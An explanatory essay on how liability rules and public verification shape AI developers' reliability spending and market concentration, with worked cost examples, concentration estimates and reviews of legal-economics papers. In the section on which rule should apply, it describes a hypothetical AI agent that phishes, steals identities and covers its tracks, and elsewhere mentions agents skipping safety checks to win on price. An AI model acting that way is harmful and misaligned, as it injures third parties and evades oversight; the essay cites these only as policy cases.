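# How liability rules and public verification affect AI developers' spending on reliability and the concentration of the AI market

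## Background: reliability, liability, verification and concentration

AI developers, the companies that train AI models, largely decide for themselves how much to spend on making those models reliable. An AI system's reliability is how rarely it fails at its task in a way that causes loss. A developer's reliability investment is what it spends on testing, training, monitoring and redesign to lower the failure rate. Liability rules and public verification could each change that spending, as well as how many developers stay in the market and how large the biggest ones grow. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Public verification means that someone independent of the developer tests its safety claims and publishes the results or the methods.

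The debate turns on four proposed effects:

1. Liability leads developers to spend more on reliability, because failures now cost them money.
2. Liability leaves the market in fewer hands, because large developers can carry the added costs more easily than small ones.
3. Public verification spreads knowledge of how to make AI systems reliable, because anyone can read the published tests and findings.
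4. The spread of that knowledge makes the market less concentrated, because small developers and newcomers no longer have to discover everything themselves.

Together they suggest an appealing policy of using liability to make developers careful and public verification to keep the market open. But each effect has its own mechanism and can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence. For example, liability might raise spending on reliability without driving out any small developers, and a verifier might publish test scores that help buyers choose but that rival engineers learn nothing from.

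### Why a developer may spend too little on reliability

Some of the harm from AI failures falls on people who are not the developer's customers. Suppose an online shop uses an AI coding agent to rewrite its checkout page, and the agent introduces a security flaw that lets thieves copy shoppers' card numbers. The shop is a deployer, meaning a company or professional that uses a developer's model in its own product or work. The shoppers bought nothing from the developer and had no say in which model the shop used. The developer may lose the shop's business, but it does not bear the shoppers' losses.

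Worthwhile testing can be unprofitable for a developer that bears only part of the losses its product causes. Suppose a $1 million round of tests would prevent $3 million of expected losses, but the developer would bear only $400,000 of them, as lost business. The developer then saves money by skipping the tests. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes the same problem across the economy, with firms that deploy unverified AI agents keeping the gains and leaving much of the risk to everyone else.

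The other reason is that customers often cannot judge reliability. Suppose a café owner asks a chatbot to check a lease, and the chatbot misses a clause that lets the landlord double the rent in the fourth year. She asked because she cannot assess the lease herself, so she cannot tell before signing whether the answer is good. She may not find out until the rent doubles, or ever if she sells the café before then. Economists use the term "credence good" for a service like this, whose quality the buyer cannot assess even after using it.

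Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, argues that AI removes one of the clues buyers once used to judge providers of expert services. A rigorous legal memorandum was expensive to write, and even more expensive for an incompetent lawyer to imitate, so clients could infer something about the author's competence from the document. An AI model can produce a persuasive memorandum for almost nothing, whether or not the analysis is sound.

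Asking a second AI model to check the first catches fewer mistakes than one might expect, because different models often make the same ones. Bauer cites Kim and colleagues, who evaluated more than 350 language models. On one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they agreed 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Bauer says this problem does not apply to tasks with a mechanical check, such as whether code compiles.

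Rare failures are hard to detect, even for a buyer who would recognise one. Suppose one system fails once in 1,000 tasks and a better one fails once in 10,000. If a buyer tries each on 100 tasks, the chance of seeing no failures is about 90 per cent for the worse system and 99 per cent for the better one, so the trial usually won't distinguish them. The buyer would need to test the worse system on around 3,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail even once. Buyers who cannot see a tenfold difference in reliability will not pay extra for it, so the developer recovers little of what it spent to achieve it. Price competition can also discourage spending on reliability. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which considers markets where AI agents take on tasks for one another, warns that agents may skip expensive safety checks to beat their rivals on price or speed.

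Developers do have some reasons of their own to invest in reliability. A well-known company loses more from a public failure than an obscure one, and *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) builds a model of market entry on that difference, although it assumes the difference rather than measuring it. Large buyers can also run their own tests. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) describes how Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, compared models on its own legal benchmark and found seven that beat its original system. Harvey then added models from two more developers. A small buyer like the café owner has no such benchmark. Underinvestment is therefore likely to be worst where buyers are small, failures are rare or slow to surface, and the losses fall on outsiders.

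### Liability standards, verification and spillovers

Liability comes in two main forms, and most legal systems use both for different activities. Under negligence, a party pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. In the checkout case, a developer that had run every test a court would expect owes the shoppers nothing under negligence. Under strict liability it could owe them the full loss. (Economists' formal models of care work out what each standard does to spending.)

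Public verification requires an independent tester who publishes the results or the test method. It excludes the tests many developers run on their own models and outside audits whose findings stay private. Published scores help buyers such as banks and hospitals choose between models, while a published method lets a rival's engineers run the same test on their own model and find the same fault.

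Reliability knowledge is knowledge of how systems fail, how to test for failures and how to prevent them. For example, engineers might discover that a coding model mishandles payment software when its instructions run very long, and develop a test that exposes the fault and training examples that fix it. If one developer pays for that discovery and others use it free, the others receive a spillover, a benefit from another firm's spending. Spillovers lower costs for everyone who receives them, but they can also weaken the incentive to make the discovery, since the firm that pays for it gains no lead over its rivals. Catalini and colleagues want policymakers to treat verification infrastructure as a public good for much the same reason that governments fund basic science.

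These costs favour large firms if they stay fixed as sales grow. Training a model is the standard example of a fixed cost, since a developer pays for it once, however many queries the model answers. Much safety testing works the same way. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published by the research institute Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 at more than $40 billion a year. Apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, every company devoted mainly to developing models was below $1 billion in the latest estimates it used. A testing programme that cost $100 million a year would take about 0.25 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, but more than 10 per cent of the revenue of any of those smaller companies. Damages usually grow with sales, because a developer with more users tends to cause more harm and owe more for it.

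### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. The usual measure is the Herfindahl index. To calculate it, square each firm's market share and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When shares are written as fractions, the index is 1 if a single firm has the whole market and close to 0 if there are many small firms. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value. United States antitrust agencies write shares as percentages, so their scale runs up to 10,000. They treat a market above 1,800 (0.18 on the fractional scale) as highly concentrated, as Akimitsu (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence*.

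Costa gives shares of enterprise spending on language models in 2025, from a venture capital firm's survey: 40 per cent for Anthropic, 27 for OpenAI and 21 for Google. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' market shares. These three squares are 0.160, 0.073 and 0.044, which add up to 0.277. If one firm held the remaining 12 per cent of the market, the index would rise to 0.291, and if hundreds of firms split it, the index would hardly change. The index is therefore about 0.28, the same as in a market split equally among three to four firms.

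Menlo Ventures' next report, *2026* (2026), gives shares of 55 per cent for Anthropic, 31 for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Those shares produce a Herfindahl index of 0.41, equivalent to about two and a half equal firms. However, Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz, which publishes another much-cited survey, invests in OpenAI. Costa compares several such series and finds that where they disagree, each tends to favour the companies its publisher has invested in.

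Revenue estimates from You and Bye avoid that conflict of interest. They put Anthropic at a reported $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026 and OpenAI at just over $40 billion, and cite an outside estimate of about $175 billion for all generative AI in June. Those two firms alone contribute 0.19 to the index. But the $175 billion includes companies that build applications on other firms' models. If the market is limited to companies devoted mainly to developing models, which excludes Google and Meta, the index is around 0.5. Accounting differences also affect the comparison. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its own share, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison. The revenue figures are better evidence than an investor's survey, but they support only a range for the index.

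Other sources count something other than money. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports which platform 162 enterprises mainly use to run AI agents. Akimitsu uses traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and counts the frontier models each organisation released. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships between companies, but notes that weighting by revenue would probably give a higher figure.

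| What the shares count | Period | Herfindahl index | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise spending on models | 2026 | 0.41 | Menlo Ventures |
| Enterprise spending on models | 2025 | 0.28 | Costa |
| Revenue, all generative AI | mid-2026 | at least 0.19 | You and Bye |
| Main agent platform of 162 enterprises | August 2026 | at least 0.18 | Marshall |
| Usage on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 0.11 | Akimitsu |
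| Frontier models released | 2025 | 0.05 | Akimitsu |
| Business relationships, AI model companies | to June 2026 | 0.04 | *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* |

Spending on AI models is more concentrated than use, partly because open models are cheap. Menlo Ventures estimates that they account for 19 per cent of enterprise usage but 4 per cent of spending. Another reason is that a few customers spend very large amounts. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data on payments that American businesses make through the finance company Ramp, and finds that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic.

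Customer counts are misleading in another way, because one business can pay more than one developer. In October 2026, 44.8 per cent of the businesses in Kharazian's data paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, but only 56.8 per cent paid for any AI, so at least 28 per cent must have paid both. These figures are adoption rates, not market shares, so squaring them would not give a Herfindahl index.

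The firms rank differently again by computing power. Google has 9 per cent of enterprise spending in the Menlo Ventures figures but owns about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Google's own models get less than that, since the company also rents chips to cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

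The right measure of concentration depends on the question. Revenue is the best guide to which developers can absorb a fixed cost or pay a large damages award. Usage is a better guide to whose failures will reach the most people, and computing power is a better guide to who could train a competing model next year.

Sources disagree even on whether the AI market has become more or less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the concentration index for AI model services fell from 0.46 in early 2023 to 0.21 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent and that of the Chinese developer DeepSeek rose from zero to 13 per cent. The enterprise spending surveys show concentration rising over roughly the same years. Anyone who claims that a new rule raised or lowered concentration in AI therefore needs to specify which of these series changed.

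A high index also does not prove that firms can overcharge or neglect quality. Akimitsu notes the standard objection that concentration can rise because better firms win customers. In a January 2026 survey that Costa cites, 81 per cent of very large companies were using or testing three or more families of models, which gives them alternatives if one developer's models become less reliable.

### Developers and deployers

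These figures are meant to describe developers, but deployers are far more numerous. Tedeschi (2026), in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, tracks nearly 20,000 businesses that take payments through Stripe and whose core product depends on AI. That excludes the hospitals, banks and law firms that use AI but whose core product does not depend on it. But Anthropic and OpenAI take 89 per cent of the revenue among 34 leading AI start-ups, including application companies, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion*.

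The two groups sometimes overlap. Developers sell finished products as well as models, and in coding they now outsell the independents. Menlo Ventures puts the developers' own coding agents at $24 billion and the rest of that market at $10 billion. Many deployers also get access to a model through a third company. In the 2025 annual reports that *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) examines, companies name Microsoft as an AI supplier in 98 reports, more than any other supplier, and OpenAI in 38.

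The same liability rule can raise concentration among developers and lower it among deployers. Suppose a law made developers strictly liable for every failure and freed deployers from liability. Some small developers might leave the market. A three-person company selling an appointment-booking assistant to dentists, however, would need less insurance and fewer lawyers, and more companies like it would open. If the law instead made deployers bear all the liability, the booking company might have to close or sell itself to a larger rival. Small developers would carry on much as before, unless the surviving deployers bought only from developers rich enough to reimburse them.

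## How liability changes one developer's spending on reliability

Economists study liability with a simple model of accidents. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner laid its foundations in the early 1970s. Posner and the economists William Landes and Steven Shavell later built it into a general theory of accident law. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard version. A party whose activity might injure others spends x on care, which for an AI developer means reliability investment. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h. The expected cost to society is therefore

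x + p(x)h

and the best level of care makes this sum as small as possible. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

A firm that harms only strangers and faces no liability has no financial reason to reduce the expected harm, p(x)h. If the law makes it pay h after every accident, its own expected cost becomes x + p(x)h, the same as society's. It then keeps spending until one more dollar saves only one dollar of expected damages, without anyone having to tell it which precautions to take.

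### An example with one developer

Suppose a developer sells 1 billion tasks a year and spends nothing on reliability. One task in 10,000 fails, and each failure costs outsiders $1,000, so the harm comes to $100 million a year. Suppose also that spending x million dollars a year on reliability would divide the failure rate by 1 + x. The first $1 million would cut the harm to $50 million. The tenth $1 million would prevent only about $900,000 of harm, less than it costs.

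Let L be the share of the harm that the developer has to pay. In millions of dollars, it minimises

100L/(1 + x) + x

where the first term is damages and the second is spending. A little more spending reduces damages at a rate of 100L/(1 + x)². The developer stops when that rate has fallen to 1, which gives

1 + x = √(100L)

| Share of harm the developer pays (L) | Reliability spending ($ million) | Remaining harm ($ million) | Spending plus harm ($ million) |
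|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.64 | 7 | 12.5 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 1.44 | 11 | 8.3 | 19.3 |

Under full liability, the developer spends $9 million on reliability, and its remaining failures cause $10 million of harm. It doesn't spend more because preventing further failures would cost more than the harm they cause. If the developer pays for only a quarter of the harm, perhaps because many victims never sue or because it lacks the money, it spends $4 million and its failures cause $20 million of harm.

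Raising L from zero to 0.25 prevents $80 million of harm, and raising it from there to 1 prevents only another $10 million. This result depends on the invented formula, in which the first few million dollars of spending greatly reduce the failure rate. If a developer had to build an expensive testing programme before its failure rate fell at all, a small share of liability might not lead it to spend anything.

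### Strict liability and negligence

The example so far assumes strict liability. Suppose instead that negligence applies and the court sets the standard of care at $9 million of spending. A developer that meets the standard pays $9 million and owes no damages. One that falls slightly short saves almost nothing on care and owes about $10 million in damages. So the developer spends $9 million, just as it would under strict liability, but the outsiders now bear the remaining $10 million of harm.

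Negligence requires the court to know much more than strict liability does. Under strict liability, the court must establish that harm occurred and that the developer's system caused it. To apply negligence well, it must also find out how much care the developer took and how much would have been best, which requires knowing how quickly failures fall as spending on reliability rises.

A court that sets the wrong standard of care can lead the developer to spend too little or too much. If it requires only $4 million, the developer spends $4 million and outsiders bear $20 million of harm. If it requires $15 million, the developer complies, because the alternative is $9 million of care plus $10 million of damages. The last $6 million prevents less than $4 million of harm. If the court requires $25 million, the developer does better to ignore the standard, spend $9 million and pay the damages.

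The records an AI system keeps also affect what a court can learn. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, finds that the best rule for medical AI could be strict liability, negligence, a safe harbour (protection from some liability in return for meeting a stated condition) or no liability, depending on what the record reveals. Chan also points out that developers can design the record as well as the medical advice, which gives them some control over the evidence courts later use.

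Negligence has an advantage over strict liability when developers expect to pay only part of the damages they owe. If the developer in the example expects to pay half, its spending falls to about $6 million under strict liability. Under a correctly set negligence standard, it still spends $9 million, because falling short would cost it at least $13 million in care and damages. In this example, the developer keeps meeting the standard unless it expects to pay less than a quarter of the damages it owes.

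Victims can sometimes reduce harm too. A shopper who checks her bank statements can cancel a stolen card before thieves use it much, but full compensation might remove her reason to check. To preserve that reason, courts can deny damages to victims who took too little care. Shavell shows that strict liability with this defence can lead both sides to take the right amount of care, although it is less simple to apply because the court has to judge the victim's care.

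#### Selling too much of a risky product

Even a perfect negligence standard doesn't control how much of a product is sold. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of taxi drivers, who owe nothing to the pedestrians they occasionally hit despite taking due care. Competition therefore keeps fares below the full cost of a ride, so passengers take too many rides and taxis cause too many accidents. Under strict liability, fares would include the expected cost of accidents.

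In the developer's case, the remaining $10 million of harm comes to 1 cent per task. That is too little to change many purchases, but other AI products could leave much more harm per task. Suppose an agent that moves money without human approval causes 50 cents of expected harm per task, even after every precaution a court would require. If each task is worth 20 cents to the customer after all other costs, every sale leaves society 30 cents worse off. The developer still makes the sale under negligence, but under strict liability it would have to charge more than the customer would pay.

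#### Research no court would demand

Courts also cannot enforce precautions they cannot observe or evaluate. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an AI developer, the most important case is probably research into methods that do not yet exist. Suppose a $2 million project has an even chance of halving the remaining $10 million of harm. It would prevent $2.5 million of harm on average in its first year alone. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to fund the project, but a negligence rule does not, because the developer already owes nothing and no court would call it careless for failing to invent something.

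Strict liability still gives a developer too little reason to do research with large spillovers. If the project above would also prevent $20 million of harm from rivals' models, the developer's own liability gives it no reason to count that benefit. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, suggests prizes and public subsidies for such research.

### Which rule should apply to AI developers?

American courts ordinarily apply negligence and generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as using explosives. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) argues that courts should drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon, because common activities can also be dangerous. This requirement matters for AI because a widely used chatbot would be hard to describe as uncommon.

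In the United States, the victim in a product liability case must show that the product was defective, even though this liability is often called strict. For a faulty design, the victim must usually show that a safer design was available at reasonable cost, which is close to showing that the manufacturer was negligent. Most states have not yet settled whether AI models count as products.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues for strict liability because courts ask only narrow questions about whether someone took enough care. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask only whether AI developers used well-established safety practices, not whether it was reasonable to build a system with certain capabilities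 at all. In the worked example, that would be like a court setting the standard at $4 million because most developers spend that much, when the best level is $9 million.

Weil also describes a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under negligence, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a particular precaution that would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible. Under a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, they could hold the developer liable by showing that the conduct would be a civil wrong if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

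*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues for negligence, partly because of how strict liability would handle misuse. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though all the model did was teach programming. Under negligence, courts can consider whether the developer should have acted differently.

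The other main argument concerns benefits that developers do not capture. Suppose a chatbot's answers about safe doses of medicine are worth $5 million a year to the public but bring the developer only $200,000. Suppose they also contribute to $1 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society still gains $4 million, but under strict liability the developer loses $800,000 and would do better training the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if answering was reasonable, so the model can keep answering.

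Shavell and Weil would both keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan argues that a general subsidy would not solve the dosage problem, because the developer would receive the money whether or not its model answered the questions. The government would need to pay for particular useful answers across an enormous range of topics, which seems impractical.

Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest for free or flat-price services, where one more useful answer brings in no extra revenue. It is weaker for the coding agent that rewrites a shop's checkout page, because the shop pays for that work and the developer can add the expected damages to the price. If the shop won't pay the higher price, the work may not be worth its risks. The misuse argument is also weaker against a strict rule limited to reliability failures, which would not cover the programming tutor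 because it did its job correctly.

Ramakrishnan moves partway towards strict liability for clear failures. A victim who showed that a model had plainly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. The two sides therefore disagree less about obvious malfunctions than the choice between strict liability and negligence suggests. They still disagree widely about misuse and about plausible advice that turns out to be wrong.

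### When buyers already punish failures

Liability does less to increase a developer's spending on reliability when the developer would lose customers after a failure anyway. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that the makers of many widely sold products already face this risk. In 1982 the painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 per cent after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Sales of Odwalla juice fell by 90 per cent after a bacterial outbreak in 1996. Regulation also makes many products safer. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the benefits of liability should include only the safety it adds to what markets and regulators already achieve, and that this may not justify its cost. For every dollar that victims of product accidents receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

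Suppose that in the worked example, the failures harm the developer's own customers, and lost sales cost it 64 cents for every dollar of harm. Without liability, it would spend $7 million on reliability. Full liability would raise that to $9 million and reduce harm by $2.5 million, a net gain of $500,000. Damages would replace the lost sales, because customers who expect full compensation have no reason to leave. But if legal expenses equal damages, paying victims $10 million would also mean $10 million in legal expenses. Counting only the effect on safety, liability would be worth that expense only if lost sales cost the developer less than about 15 cents per dollar of harm.

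Buyers can apply this pressure only if they know which products are dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell accept that it weakens when harms are small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to a product. Shavell shows that even accurate knowledge of average risk is not enough. If diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but not which restaurants are safer, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals. Many buyers of AI similarly cannot tell which developers' products are safer.

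Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that Polinsky and Shavell demand stronger evidence for liability than for its alternatives. The case against liability rests partly on studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines that found no measurable gain in safety. Goldberg and Zipursky consider these studies too few and too weak to justify abandoning a whole body of law. They also object that Polinsky and Shavell barely consider the failures of markets and regulators. Markets can react slowly. Defective Firestone tyres, for example, probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall.

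Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that lawsuits strengthen the pressure from customers and regulators. A lawsuit can uncover facts that reach the news and alert both groups. If courts stopped hearing these cases, buyers might know less and punish fewer failures. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this effect but give it less weight. Goldberg and Zipursky add that if liability and regulation do duplicate each other, that is as much a reason to cut regulation as to cut liability.

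Polinsky and Shavell's objection probably applies to some AI failures, but less often than to failures of cars or medicines. Small buyers like the café owner may never discover a failure, so they cannot punish the developer for it. Government regulation of AI models is also far lighter than regulation of aircraft or drugs, so liability duplicates less of what regulators already do.

The objection largely disappears when failures harm outsiders. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this, citing fishermen who lose their income after an oil spill. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill to $23.6 billion in the next. In the worked example, a developer that loses no sales when it harms outsiders spends nothing on reliability and causes $100 million of harm. Full liability reduces the total of spending and harm to $19 million. Even with another $10 million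 in legal expenses, society is $71 million better off.

In the checkout case, the developer has slightly more reason to spend on reliability, because shoppers could blame the shop and the shop could drop the developer. But that would happen only if someone traced the stolen card numbers to the agent's code and the shop lost enough business to care.

### Damages above the harm and extreme risks

In the one-developer example, making damages larger than the harm wastes money. At 1.44 times the harm, the developer spends $11 million, and the extra $2 million prevents only $1.7 million of harm. *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, a paper by Chen and Hua in *The Economic Journal*, finds that higher damages can still be desirable when the model includes two complications. Chen and Hua study products such as self-driving vehicles, where either the human or the AI can cause an accident that harms third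 parties. The developer decides how much autonomy to give the AI. The AI may also create an extreme risk, with losses so large that making the developer pay them in full is impractical.

Extra damages for ordinary accidents could keep a developer from overusing autonomy when it could never pay for a disaster. Suppose each mile of autonomous driving causes 2 cents of ordinary accident losses and adds 1 cent of expected loss from such a disaster. A developer that pays only for the ordinary losses bears too little of the cost and uses too much autonomy. Raising damages for ordinary accidents by half brings its cost up to the full 3 cents. Chen and Hua find that higher damages can increase social welfare in this way even if they reduce the developer's spending on research and development. They also find that a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both autonomy and research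 when the research reduces the AI's general risk.

The solution does not work for research aimed only at preventing the disaster. In the invented case, such research would leave ordinary accidents unchanged, so the developer would still pay 3 cents a mile and gain nothing from the research. Weil proposes a more targeted version, with punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents associated with an uninsurable risk. Research that prevented near misses would then save the developer money. But Weil accepts that this would not work for a disaster with no smaller accidents before it. Chen and Hua find that no liability rule achieves full efficiency when research targets the extreme risk, and that regulations limiting the risk directly can do better.

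## How liability works when developers, deployers and users share control

The legally liable party may not be the one that bears the cost, or the one that spends more on reliability. In the checkout case, the developer could have prevented the theft by training the coding agent better, the shop by testing the new page, and a programmer at the shop by reading the code. Making any one of them liable changes the prices and contracts between them.

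### Passing liability on through prices and contracts

Suppose the agent causes $10 of expected losses to shoppers on each job. If the developer has to pay, it can add $10 to its price. If the shop has to pay, it will offer $10 less for the agent. The shop's total cost and the developer's profit are the same either way.

The developer's spending on reliability can also be the same whether the developer or the shop is liable. Suppose the developer could cut the expected losses from $10 to $4 by spending $3 per job. If the developer is liable, it would spend the $3 to save $6. If the shop is liable, the safer agent is worth $6 more to the shop, so the developer can recover its $3 through a higher price.

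This equivalence fails if the shop cannot tell that the agent has improved, because then it won't pay more. It also fails if the shop bargains the price increase down to $2, which doesn't cover the developer's cost. And a party that cannot afford the damages will not take full account of them.

Contracts can also move liability. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over material its AI had generated. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) suggests that such a promise could attract customers and commit Microsoft to spending more on avoiding infringement. Other developers use disclaimers that tell users to verify the output, which may move some responsibility to users. Product liability law often stops companies from limiting their liability by contract, though they can still raise their prices. The paper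 cites the European Union's revised directive, which covers AI systems, as an example of such law.

### One developer and several competing deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which the developer captures only part of the benefit of its safety work. One developer supplies a model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. The chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. At first, only the agencies bear the cost of such accidents, through fines and damage to their reputations. Events happen in this order:

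1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety.
2. It bargains with each agency separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety work of its own to add.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell and compete for customers.

Safety work means collecting examples and training the model on them. An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/N^β

where a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the extra cost of accidents that training can prevent, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as the number of useful examples, N, grows. That number is

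N = k + n^ρ

where k is the number of examples the agency collects and n is the number the developer collects. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the developer's general examples fit an agency's business less well than the agency's own.

Suppose β is 1, each example costs an agency $100, and accidents cost it $100 million a year divided by N, the number of useful examples. The agency does best with 1,000 useful examples, which leave it with $100,000 of accident costs. It adds 600 examples if the developer's work is already worth 400, and 300 if that work is worth 700. The developer's extra spending therefore saves the agency money but does not reduce accidents until the developer's work is worth more than 1,000 examples. At 1,500, the agency adds none and accidents fall by a third. Tsoy finds that, in general, agencies cut back when the developer does more, but never by enough to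 reduce the combined total of useful examples.

#### Fines raise safety spending and cut profits

If fines double the cost of each accident, the agency wants about 1,410 useful examples, and accidents fall by 29 per cent. Its combined accident and safety costs rise by about $83,000. The developer bears part of this increase through a lower fee, because the chatbot is now worth less to the agency. Tsoy similarly finds that fines raise total safety investment but reduce profits, which could slow adoption of AI.

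In this example, though, all of the extra safety spending comes from the agencies. While they are still collecting examples of their own, each useful example from the developer saves them $100 regardless of the fine, so a higher fine gives the developer no reason to do more. In Tsoy's formulas, fines raise the developer's spending only when the developer already does so much that the agencies do nothing. So even if liability makes AI products more reliable, it may not make developers spend more.

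#### Why the developer may spend too little

Suppose a $300,000 training programme would save each of ten agencies $50,000. The programme is worth $500,000 to them in total, but the developer negotiates with each agency separately, after spending the money. If the developer gets half of the benefit in each negotiation, it would recover only $250,000, so it does not run the programme. The agencies would gain by paying for it jointly, but no single agency has a reason to pay the whole cost. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the developer could help.

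A flat subscription encourages the developer to spend more on safety than a charge for each use does, because a usage charge raises the agencies' costs and reduces their sales. With ten agencies selling close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical products), the formulas imply that the developer earns about a third less from a usage charge for the same safety work.

Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies' own spending. An agency that lowers its accident costs can take customers from its rivals, so each spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This spending may not be too much for society, because the industry's profits leave out any harm to customers that fines do not cover.

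#### Making the developer liable

In an extension, Tsoy makes the developer liable as well. If the law only shifts some of the existing liability to the developer, safety investment and profits stay the same and the developer's fees rise. For example, if the law moves $40,000 of an agency's expected liability to the developer, the developer charges the agency $40,000 more.

The result assumes that fees depend on usage and that the two sides bargain over the agency's safety work as well as the fee. The second assumption matters because an agency that bears only half of its accident costs would stop at about 710 useful examples on its own, when 1,000 would be best for the two companies together. The contract has to require the rest, and the developer must be able to check that the agency complies. A large developer might be able to do this with a bank, but probably not with thousands of small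 shops.

Adding developer liability to what the agencies already owe affects safety spending in two opposite ways. It makes accidents more expensive for the developer, which encourages spending on safety. But it also makes the whole business less profitable, which reduces sales, so each dollar spent on safety prevents fewer accidents. Tsoy finds that the first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the accidents.

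#### What the model leaves out

Tsoy's main model has one developer and identical deployers, and none of them leaves the market. It therefore cannot show whether liability makes the market for AI models more concentrated. It also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only failures that more training data would steadily reduce.

Tsoy sketches a version with several developers in which deployers find it hard to switch developers. Competition lowers the fees, but safety investment stays the same. The sketch assumes a fixed set of developers, so it doesn't show how many could afford to stay in the market. Deployers that use open models, which anyone can download, generally end up with less total safety investment because they lose the benefit of the developer's extra training.

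### When a weak safety standard backfires

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard below the level that deployers already reach has no effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that such a standard can make products less safe. Its model covers minimum standards rather than liability. One developer first makes the product safer, and one deployer then improves its safety further.

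Suppose each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the developer and deployer split equally, and adding x units of safety costs a company x². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5 and each company earns a profit of about 0.19. Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to sell a product with safety of at least 0.49. The developer can add nothing and leave the deployer to add all 0.49. The deployer then earns almost nothing, but still slightly more than if it left the market. The developer's profit rises to about 0.25, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

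That fall is small, but a weaker standard can reduce safety further. If the revenue split stays equal, a standard of 0.38 reduces safety to 0.38. A standard below about 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by continuing to do its share. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some standard below the unregulated level will reduce safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

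The results differ mainly because the companies agree on payment at different times. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they fix the revenue split before either company invests, so the developer can leave work to the deployer without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the developer has invested, so a developer that does less safety work leaves each deployer with higher costs and receives a lower fee.

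The outcome also depends on whether each additional unit of safety work costs more than the one before. In Laufer and colleagues' model, it does. An unregulated deployer therefore adds 0.25 units whatever the developer has done, and a developer that cuts its own work loses revenue. The standard forces the deployer to make up the difference, so the developer no longer loses that revenue. In Tsoy's model, an agency pays the same for every example and fills the gap even without a standard.

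If a negligence rule applied only to deployers and courts demanded little care, a developer could leave deployers to provide that care. Strict liability is less likely to have this effect because it sets no level of safety that a deployer must reach.

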